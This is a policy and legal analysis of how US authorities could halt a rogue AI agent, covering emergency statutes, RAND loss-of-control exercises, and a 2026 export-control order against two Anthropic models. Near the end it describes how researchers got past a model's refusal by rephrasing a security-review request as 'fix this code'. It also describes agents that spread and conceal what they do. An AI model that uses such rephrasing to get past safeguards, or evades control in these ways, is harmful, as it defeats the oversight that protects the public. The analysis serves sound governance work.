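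National borders are a harder limit on these operations. In the Coreflood, KV and PlugX operations, the FBI sent its disabling commands only to machines in the United States. It gave the addresses of foreign Coreflood victims to police in their countries, and Estonia seized several older control servers at the FBI's request. For PlugX, the FBI depended on the French authorities, who led the international operation. Stopping an agent with copies in 30 countries would require many such arrangements, and some governments might refuse.

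Investigators may also not know that a computer is abroad until they have accessed it. In a bomb-threat case described by the Congressional Research Service, a Colorado judge approved a remote search of an unknown suspect's computer. IP addresses from the search suggested that the suspect was in Tehran.

### Objections and the government's replies

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) warned before the rule changed that one warrant could let the police search thousands or millions of computers, including those of crime victims. It argued that such a warrant might violate the Fourth Amendment, which requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched. Judge Smith had raised a similar concern in 2013, noting that investigators who don't know where a computer is might enter an innocent person's machine.

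Supporters replied that the change gave the police no new power to hack. The Federalist Society's *Amendments to Federal Criminal Rule 41 Address Venue, Not Hacking Powers* makes the same argument in its title. The drafting committee's note, in papers published by the U.S. Courts (2015), leaves open the constitutional question of how specific a warrant for a remote search must be.

The argument about venue is correct but understates the rule change's practical effect. Few investigators would have sought 94 warrants at once, so letting one judge approve the whole operation made large cleanups possible. Opponents thought Congress itself should make such an important change. Caldwell, who headed the Justice Department's Criminal Division, defended the process in *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants*, pointing to three years of deliberation with written comments and public testimony.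 Two bills to block the change failed.

The FBI cites *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) to justify entering victims' computers without consent. In that case, the Supreme Court held that the police may get a warrant to search an innocent person's property if they have probable cause to believe it contains evidence of a crime. The precedent clearly supports searching the routers, but less clearly supports changing their settings, though the KV changes were small and owners could reverse them. Disabling an agent might mean shutting down a server that a business needs, which would be a much greater intrusion.

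The FBI delays notice because hackers who learn of an operation can alter their malware before the FBI reaches every machine. An agent that could read the news could likewise alter its own code. Still, some owners of PlugX-infected computers may have waited more than four months to learn that the FBI had sent commands to their machines. Even then, they would have learned of it only if their internet provider passed on the message or they saw the public announcement.

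The FBI tries to limit the risk of damage by testing its commands and keeping them narrow. For the Exchange operation, it tried the deletion command on its own server and briefed an outside expert on the code. In the KV operation, it left any other malware on the routers alone. The Justice Department says the KV and PlugX operations didn't affect the machines' legitimate functions. That is reassuring about simple commands aimed at well-understood malware, but agents that had adapted to each machine would be harder to test against. Rule 41 also provides no compensation for an owner whose computer the FBI breaks by mistake.

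## Emergency powers over networks, electricity and property

The FBI needed weeks or months to prepare its botnet operations, and a judge had to approve each one. Several federal statutes let the President or a cabinet secretary act faster by making a finding and then giving the order. Congress wrote most of these statutes with wars, foreign enemies or shortages in mind.

Suppose the agent on the rented server has moved on from one hospital to dozens. It still runs in a single American data center. Its operator is an American firm that did not intend this, and the host refuses to suspend the account. The police could apply for an ordinary warrant to seize the server, but the President wants it shut down within the hour. Five statutes might authorize the President to order that.

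| Power | What must happen first | Who can receive an order | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 706, wires | The President proclaims a war or threat of war | Owners of wire communication facilities | Up to six months after the war or threat ends |
| Section 706, radio | The President proclaims a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency | Owners of radio stations and some other transmitters | No fixed limit |
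| IEEPA | The President declares a national emergency over a foreign threat | Anyone under American jurisdiction who deals with foreign-linked property | One year, renewable |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The President finds the order necessary or appropriate for national defense | Companies that can supply the goods or services | No fixed limit, but Congress must keep renewing the Act |
| Section 215A | The President identifies a grid security emergency in writing | Grid reliability bodies, and owners, users and operators of critical electric infrastructure | 15 days, renewable |
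| 44 U.S.C. 3553 | The Secretary of Homeland Security knows of or reasonably suspects a substantial threat to an agency's information security | Heads of federal civilian agencies | No fixed limit |

The President can declare a national emergency quickly. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump’s Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that he sends Congress a proclamation, publishes it in the Federal Register and names the statutes he plans to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but only by passing a law, which the President can veto.

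### Closing a network under section 706

Section 706 of the Communications Act, 47 U.S.C. 606, is the closest thing in American law to a power to shut down the internet. It lets the President "cause the closing of any facility or station for wire communication" and remove its equipment. The Act defines wire communication broadly enough to cover fiber-optic cables and the equipment that serves them. The President could therefore probably close the data center's connection to the outside world, which would leave the agent running but unable to reach any hospital. Closing the servers themselves is harder to justify, because they send signals but mainly compute.

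For wires, however, the President must first proclaim a "state or threat of war involving the United States", which an accident at an American software firm would not be. Congress added this power on January 26, 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor. The President had held a similar power during the First World War, but it was no longer in force, according to a report to Congress on the bill.

The radio power is much easier to use, since any "other national emergency" is enough. The text does not extend that trigger to wires, although JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a critical commentary, describes the whole section as available in wartime or a national emergency. The distinction is odd when applied to AI, because in an ordinary national emergency the President could close the cell towers through which an agent steers delivery robots, but he would need a threat of war to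 close the fiber line into the data center where the agent runs.

The president might proclaim a threat of war anyway, especially in the first hours, when nobody could rule out that a foreign government was responsible. Judges are reluctant to overrule a president on whether such a threat exists. The proclamation would become harder to defend once investigators had traced the agent to a small firm in Ohio.

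In 2010, critics accused a Senate cybersecurity bill of creating an "internet kill switch". Its sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the President nearly unchecked power to close wire facilities, and that their bill would be narrower.

The compensation rules give the government a financial reason to close a facility rather than take it over. According to the U.S. Code, the government owes the owner just compensation if it uses or controls a facility. An owner who thinks the offer is too low receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more. The statute provides no compensation to an owner whose facility the President only closes. A company that willfully disobeys can be fined at most $5,000, unless it meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. An individual can be imprisoned for up to a year.

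Once the President has made the proclamation, a standing delegation lets the Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, a White House adviser, exercise these powers. The host would have no reason to expect a shutdown order from that office and might well take time to check that it was genuine.

### IEEPA and the foreign connection

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the main legal basis for American economic sanctions. In a declared emergency, it lets the President "prevent or prohibit" the "use" of property, which includes a rented server. Read alone, those words would allow the President to order a hosting company to stop a rogue system running on its servers. A company that obeyed in good faith would have a defense if its customer sued.

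To use emergency powers over property, the President must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. These powers cover only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

The property condition is the easier of the two to meet, because the Treasury Department's sanctions rules count almost any interest, direct or indirect. Government lawyers might point to a foreign investor in the operator or a foreign developer's rights in the model. But having a foreign investor doesn't make an accident in the United States a foreign threat. The government would have a stronger argument if the agent copied itself to servers abroad and attacked from there, although the operator could reply that the threat began in the United States.

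IEEPA fits a foreign attack far better. In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad, which lets the Treasury freeze the property of people involved. If a foreign intelligence service had rented the server, the President could rely on a similar order to make the host cut the service off.

The U.S. Supreme Court most recently addressed the scope of IEEPA in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. President Trump had used the statute to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. Six justices held that the power to "regulate" importation doesn't include the power to tax it. They noted that the statute lists nine verbs, each describing a way to sanction foreign actors or control domestic ones engaged in foreign commerce, and that none refers to raising revenue.

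The ruling does little to limit a president's power to block or prohibit something, because IEEPA expressly lists those powers. It matters more for attempts to stretch IEEPA to cover a purely domestic agent. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that emergency statutes are not exempt from the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before it delegates a power of great economic or political importance. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of the opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text. Under either approach, a lower court could hold the President to the foreign-threat condition, which the statute states plainly.

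IEEPA also exempts informational materials, such as films and publications. In 2020, federal courts relied on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. The operator of a chatbot could make a similar argument, but it would be weak for an agent that overwrites drug orders.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on export controls, a separate body of law.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

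Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Title I gives the President his main powers of compulsion under the Act. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) divides these into two. The government can require a company to fill its order before anyone else's. It can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the President considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. The Act defines national defense to include protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, so responding to an attack on dozens of hospitals would probably qualify.

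The government could try to use the allocation power to halt an agent. The President would allocate the host's servers to the government, leaving no room for the agent. The Act's wording might allow this, but Congress designed the power to obtain things the government needs, and here the government would be taking the servers only to keep someone else from using them. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, argues that the Act's text and history limit its use on AI, and that parts of President Biden's executive order on AI exceeded the Act.

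Title II of the original Act gave the President a more suitable power, the power to requisition property. Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

The Act could work well for getting the government help. Federal investigators could place a priority order for an AI company's service and be served before other customers. They would have more trouble getting a version without the usual safeguards, because the Act's regulations normally let a company reject an order for a service it doesn't perform. Those safeguards had kept Hugging Face's staff from using commercial models in their investigation.

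In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms for using its models. Anthropic was refusing to allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought the government had a respectable argument for using the Act to remove those restrictions from the contract, and a weaker one for using it to make Anthropic retrain the model.

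Most recent uses of the Act are unrelated to war or software. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes grants for power lines, coal plants and a gas pipeline, all from a $1 billion fund that Congress created in 2025. The grants were made under Title III, which lets the government pay companies to expand production. They show how loosely presidents can read "national defense", but they don't establish any power to order a shutdown.

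The Act also has to be in force when the emergency comes, and its main powers lapsed from October to November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* gives September 30, 2026, as the next expiry date for most of them, though *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that President Trump invoked the Act again in October. A few provisions never expire, including the clause that protects companies from liability for obeying an order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

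### Cutting the power

Data centers need electricity, so cutting it off is one way to stop an agent. In 2015, Congress created an emergency power over the grid in section 215A of the Federal Power Act (16 U.S.C. 824o-1). Once the President has identified a grid security emergency in writing, the Secretary of Energy may issue whatever orders the Secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the grid's reliability, without first giving notice or holding a hearing.

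The emergency must threaten the grid. A cyberattack qualifies if it is a "malicious act using electronic communication" that disrupts, or is about to disrupt, systems essential to the grid's reliability. The statute also covers electromagnetic pulses, solar storms and physical attacks. An agent that harmed only hospitals would not create a qualifying emergency, even if it endangered many patients.

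If the agent attacked a power company, the statute would be useful, though its operator might object that a malfunction isn't "malicious". Prosecutors face a similar problem under the CFAA. The Secretary could reply that breaking into a control system is malicious whoever or whatever does it, and the order would probably expire before a court decided the point.

The Secretary might use the power against a data center in two ways. The Secretary could order the electric utility to disconnect the building, but most data centers have backup batteries and diesel generators, so the agent could keep working for hours or days. The Secretary could instead order the data center itself to shut down, on the theory that it is a "user" of critical electric infrastructure. That theory is strongest for a very large data center connected directly to high-voltage transmission lines. It is weaker for one on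 a local distribution line, which the statute's definition of the bulk power system excludes.

Either order would cut off service to every customer in the building, including any hospital that keeps its records there. It would also cut off the host's own staff, who might have been able to stop only the server at issue if persuaded.

Section 215A handles mistaken orders better than the other statutes do. Each order expires after 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it only if the President finds that the emergency continues. Companies that incur substantial costs complying with an order may be able to recover them under rules set by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

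### Directives that bind only federal agencies

The Department of Homeland Security can quickly order a system off the network if the government uses it. Under 44 U.S.C. 3553, the Secretary may issue an emergency directive telling the head of a civilian agency to take "any lawful action" to protect an information system. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) normally issues these directives.

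In December 2020, the public learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. CISA issued a directive that day ordering federal agencies to disconnect or power down the affected products immediately. Thousands of private companies had also installed the update, but CISA could only urge them to do the same.

Under the statute, a directive can apply to a system in a private data center only if a contractor runs it on an agency's behalf. The Department of Homeland Security could, for example, tell the Department of Veterans Affairs to suspend an AI agent running for it on a commercial cloud. Veterans Affairs would then carry out the order using its rights as a customer. CISA has no authority over military, intelligence or other national security systems.

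The department thus has roughly an owner's rights over the government's civilian systems. If the agent on the rented server attacked a veterans' hospital, the department could order the hospital to block the agent or unplug the hospital's own machines, but it could not order the company hosting the server to do anything.

### When the President acts without a statute

None of these statutes clearly applies to a purely domestic agent that went rogue by accident and isn't threatening the grid. The President might then claim that his constitutional duty to protect the country gives him enough authority to act, and send federal agents to switch off the server.

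In April 1952, facing a steel strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to do so, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given it to him. The government had not used the requisition power then in the Defense Production Act. It told the Court that the procedure was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis.

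Lawyers now mostly rely on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, in which he wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act goes against Congress's wishes. Truman's seizure fell into the weakest category because Congress had considered giving presidents such a power five years earlier and decided not to.

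An order to shut down the agent would probably fall in the uncertain middle category, where Congress has said nothing. The government could distinguish *Youngstown*, where the President tried to run an industry, by arguing that this order would stop a machine that was injuring people. It could also cite the *Prize Cases* of 1863, in which the Court held that a president may resist an armed attack without waiting for Congress. This would help most if the agent looked like a foreign weapon. The host could answer that Congress has specified when the President may close communication facilities, and that a domestic accident isn't one of those occasions.

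If Congress rejected a bill allowing halt orders for AI, the host's argument would be stronger, because the President would be claiming a power that Congress had refused him. A bill that ran out of time would be weaker evidence of refusal.

### Entering without a warrant

Even a president with statutory authority must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which generally requires a warrant before officials enter private premises. Courts make an exception for emergencies ("exigent circumstances"). In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), the Supreme Court held that police may enter a home without a warrant if they have an objectively reasonable basis for believing that someone inside is seriously injured or about to be.

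The closest comparison to an emergency at a data center is a fire. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Supreme Court held that firefighters need no warrant to enter a burning building and may stay for a reasonable time to investigate the cause. Officials who came back weeks later did need a warrant. By the same reasoning, the FBI could enter a data center without a warrant to disconnect a server that was endangering patients, but would need one to return and read the customer's files.

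Courts also consider how long it would take to get a warrant. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), a drunk-driving case, the Court held that the steady loss of alcohol from a driver's blood is not an emergency in every case. It told judges to look at all the circumstances, including how quickly the police could have reached a magistrate. FBI agents can apply for a warrant by telephone. If the AI agent on the server had been deleting appointments for two days, a court might ask why the FBI had not applied for one. If it had just started changing the doses on infusion pumps, a court probably would not expect the FBI to wait.

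The FBI needs to know which building to enter for legal as well as practical reasons, because an emergency entry requires a reasonable belief that the emergency involves that particular place. In the Hugging Face case, an emergency entry at the visible source of the attack would have targeted an innocent customer's application.

The exception excuses the lack of a warrant, but it doesn't authorize everything an official might want to do once inside, such as deleting software or shutting down the whole floor. Courts have worked out its limits mostly in cases about buildings, vehicles and bodies. They have settled much less about how it applies to an official who logs in to a server remotely.

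### Who pays when the government destroys property

Under private necessity, a person who damages someone else's property to save himself must pay for the damage. American law is less favorable to owners when someone destroys their property to save the public.

During a fire in San Francisco in 1849, the city's chief official had Pascal Surocco's house blown up to create a firebreak. California's Supreme Court held in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853) that the official owed Surocco nothing, even for goods Surocco could have carried out in time. During World War II, the Army demolished oil companies' facilities in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The government paid for the fuel and equipment the Army used, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) that the government didn't have to pay for the demolished facilities.

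*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) is perhaps closer to the case of an agent. Virginia ordered the owners of red cedars to cut them down because the trees carried a fungus that was ruining nearby apple orchards. The cedars were healthy enough, and their owners had done nothing wrong. The Court held that the state could choose to save the more valuable apples without paying for the cedars.

If the FBI disabled a hosting company's servers during an emergency, the company and any other customers using those servers could bear the loss. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes property for public use, but courts often don't count emergency destruction as a taking. In 2020, police in McKinney, Texas, wrecked Vicki Baker's house while trying to catch a fugitive hiding in it. A federal appeals court rejected her Fifth Amendment claim, and the Supreme Court declined to hear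 the case in 2024. Justices Sotomayor and Gorsuch called the question important and unresolved.

Private parties can also claim public necessity as a defense. Under the leading summary of American tort law, anyone may damage movable property if they reasonably believe it necessary to avert a public disaster. The hospital's team might qualify if the agent were endangering a whole city, and would then owe the operator no compensation. But like private necessity, this defense might not protect them from prosecution under the CFAA.

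### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

How senior officials would use such powers is largely guesswork, because no president has faced a rogue agent on this scale. The research organization RAND tried to find out by having people act out a meeting of such officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes four runs of the two-hour exercise, called "Robot Insurgency".

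Fifty people took part over the four runs. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which brings together the cabinet members responsible for security, and had to recommend a course of action to the President.

In the first half, a cyberattack had hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way in other countries, and nobody knew who was behind them. By the second half, set a week later, the government had established that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had taken over factories, and they did not communicate or reveal any motive.

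The players spent much of the first half arguing about who was behind the attack, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. They considered an attack by China an act of war that called for a show of force around Taiwan. If a rogue agent was responsible, they would quickly need China's help to lock down networks. Some measures made sense either way, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

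The President's emergency powers would also depend on who the attacker was. An attack by China would satisfy both the war trigger in section 706 and IEEPA's foreign-threat condition. The same damage from an American company's agent might satisfy neither. A president who proclaimed a threat of war in the first week could lose the legal basis for the shutdown in the second if the attacker turned out to be such an agent, even though the need for a shutdown was clearest by then.

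All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect infrastructure before the agents reached it, but doubted that the government could do either. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Any shutdown would have to go through the companies that make and run the machines, some of them foreign. Participants suggested building physical switches into robots and vehicles, though two groups discussed the risks to security and civil rights.

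Participants also wanted ways to attack the agents directly, from cutting off a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. In two runs, they disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some saw this as civil defense, while others feared people would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five kinds of plan that the participants wanted, including secure communications, backups for critical systems, a back channel to China and rules of engagement for dealing with an agent. Neither list includes legal authority to order a shutdown. The participants may have assumed that the President would have it, or they may not have had time to reach the question in two hours. Officials in a real meeting would have to ask about legal authority before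 they sent the first order.

The exercise is better evidence of what such a group would worry about than of what would work. RAND chose a scenario in which humans had already lost control, and most of the players were analysts who would not take part in the real decisions. By the second half of the exercise, many of them thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but that view reflects the scenario as much as the country's defenses.

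### Deciding when an emergency has begun

A second RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), covers the earlier stage, when officials still have to recognize the problem. It defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results. The study found no agreement on which abilities or warning signs matter most, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response.

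Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria, and that developers set rules for escalating an incident and practice them regularly. They also recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and track computing resources. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

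The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a scale of warning levels that could supply a threshold for emergency powers. At level 3, several incidents in real use follow a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, measurable harm or signs that a system is strategically concealing what it does. At level 5, control mechanisms have broken down and corrective measures no longer work. If Congress tied an emergency power to this scale, level 5 would be too late. Level 3 might trigger the power too often, since companies already report repeated misbehavior by their agents without anyone thinking the country is in danger.

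*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Emergency powers can help only when control can still be regained. For the other cases, the paper recommends investing now in resilience to limit what an AI system could attack.

### Whether the existing powers are enough

The case for leaving the law alone is that its wording is broad and companies rarely challenge it. If the White House calls a hosting company about dying patients, the company will probably not ask which law authorizes the request. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who observes that merely having a possible power available can be enough to get a result through consultation. The June 2026 order also supports this view, because Anthropic complied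 within hours although the legal basis was open to argument.

The government and hosts can also arrange cooperation beforehand. Ball and Frazier (2026) argue that the administration has no authority to force AI companies to submit their models for vetting, but could set up a voluntary system through CISA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A similar agreement could give the government a number to call at each large host and specify what evidence the host would want before it acted.

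Critics reply that this amounts to government by pressure. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's view that the June order shows enormous power over frontier AI with no coherent legal framework for using it. An article in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, describes the present tools as blunt and says the processes behind them are opaque and vulnerable to politics. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, points out that no federal plan sets out what should happen when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold.

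Each statute was written for some other danger, as the critics say, and none fits an accident by an American company on American servers, which is the kind of case that has actually happened. The defenders are right that most hosts would cooperate, but their argument fails for a host that refuses, or for an operator who runs the agent on his own hardware and thinks the government is overreacting. Pressure works best on large companies with federal contracts and reputations to protect, which are the least likely to need it. Against anyone else, the government would probably have to rely on a warrant or the emergency exception, one server at a time.

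A new emergency power would risk being overused. Justice Jackson warned in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and Chief Justice Roberts quoted him in the tariff case. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, which President Carter declared in 1979 over the hostages in Iran. The article in War on the Rocks proposes a permanent agency to review the security of AI models, with purpose-built emergency remedies and safeguards against capture by the industry. A 15-day limit like the one in Section 215A could be a further safeguard, because the President would have to look at the evidence again before an order could continue.

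## The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026

In June 2026 the U.S. government forced two AI models offline without declaring an emergency. It relied on export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad and does not authorize the government to shut anything down.

The models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are two versions of one Anthropic system that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organizations that use it to defend their networks. It released Fable to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and route them to a weaker model.

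### From Amazon's warning to the return of Fable

Amazon researchers testing Fable found a way around its safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

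| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models. |
| June 11 | Jassy speaks to Bessent. |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down. |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter. |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline worldwide. |
| June 26 | Commerce lets selected partners use Mythos again. |
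| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models. |
| July 1 | Fable returns for all users. |

The phone call had no legal force, and Anthropic left the models running. But according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened in the letter to impose criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic exported or transferred either model without a license "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

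The order formally allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Lutnick seems to have wanted this. The blogger Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, relays a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening in which Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the order meant the company couldn't make the model available.

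The models came back in stages. Lutnick's letter of June 26, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, dropped the license requirement for a list of organizations and their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable returned only after Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

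### The legal basis

The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on June 16, so the public knows the order's legal basis only through the press.

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian products and know-how that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and applies the rules. Under its "deemed export" rule, the law treats a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as having exported it to that person's home country. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

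BIS can also require a company to get a license for particular transactions by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The department had never used one to keep a product from all foreigners worldwide.

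Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither fits the order well. The first is section 744.22 of the export regulations. According to the text on the BIS website, it allows an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia, Iran or a few other countries. But the order also covered Canadians and Britons. Zvi relays reports that the administration refused to exempt the United Kingdom, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that there was some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide license requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

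The second provision lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had first consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the statute requires, and, if not, what allowed it to skip those steps. They also asked for the evidence behind the order, since Lutnick had given none in his letter.

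### Weights, outputs and remote use

Even if Commerce followed the right procedure, it could control only exports. The day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein identified three things Commerce might be treating as the export: the model weights, the model's answers, or any use of the running model.

Fable's weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable, so controlling them would affect only staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein points out that those staff might include some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

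Controlling the models' answers is harder to justify. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which could cover instructions for building a cyberweapon. On that theory, a ban on all foreign access would be a precaution against dangerous answers, and whether it was justified would depend on how well Anthropic's filters worked. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter targeted the models rather than particular answers and did not specify which controlled items the answers might help someone build.

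The government needed to control remote use, but existing law gives it the least support there. Someone who sends Fable a question receives a reply but not the weights or source code. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which letting people use software over the internet is not an export as long as they don't receive the technology or source code.

The government's best counterargument is probably distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. A foreign laboratory that asks Fable enough questions might recover some of its abilities without seeing the weights, a risk Anthropic has often warned about. But the regulations already deal with a similar problem. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that computers run, yet the *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that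 giving a foreigner object code is not a deemed export.

Congress had also been treating remote use as a gap in the law. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). Supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from using cloud services to rent advanced American chips that they are barred from buying. The sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items." The Senate had not passed the bill when Lutnick sent his letter, and on June 25 the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress to enact it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026)).

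The vote and the three advisory opinions together make the remote-use theory look weak, although the vote doesn't prove that Commerce lacked the power, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm what an agency can already do. The government had its strongest legal case for controlling the weights, but an order limited to them would not have cut off any customer's access to Fable.

No court had ruled on these questions by the time the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which gave the company most of what it wanted.

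Anthropic had good reasons to comply even if it disagreed with the government's reading. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge a federal agency. Zvi thought that Anthropic would probably win if a judge considered the merits, but that getting that far would be difficult and suing would end most hope of a settlement.

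### How serious the flaw was

Officials said they acted only after Anthropic refused to. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, whom Rozenshtein quotes, the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's response had destroyed trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

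An official also told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the threshold Mythos had set. If that's right, a hole in Fable's safeguards is more dangerous than the same hole in a weaker model's, because it gives access to greater capabilities. That the Amazon researchers got past the safeguards would then matter more than what they got out of Fable.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that three other models found the same vulnerabilities in tests. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same,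 including its small Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. By her account, quoted by Zvi, Fable refused when the researchers asked it to review code for security issues, so they asked it to "fix this code" instead. It did, and they turned its fixes into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

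Anthropic has the stronger technical argument, based on the public evidence. Much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, but the government published nothing to contradict it. Anthropic also says government testers who examined the old and new safeguards agreed both were extremely strong.

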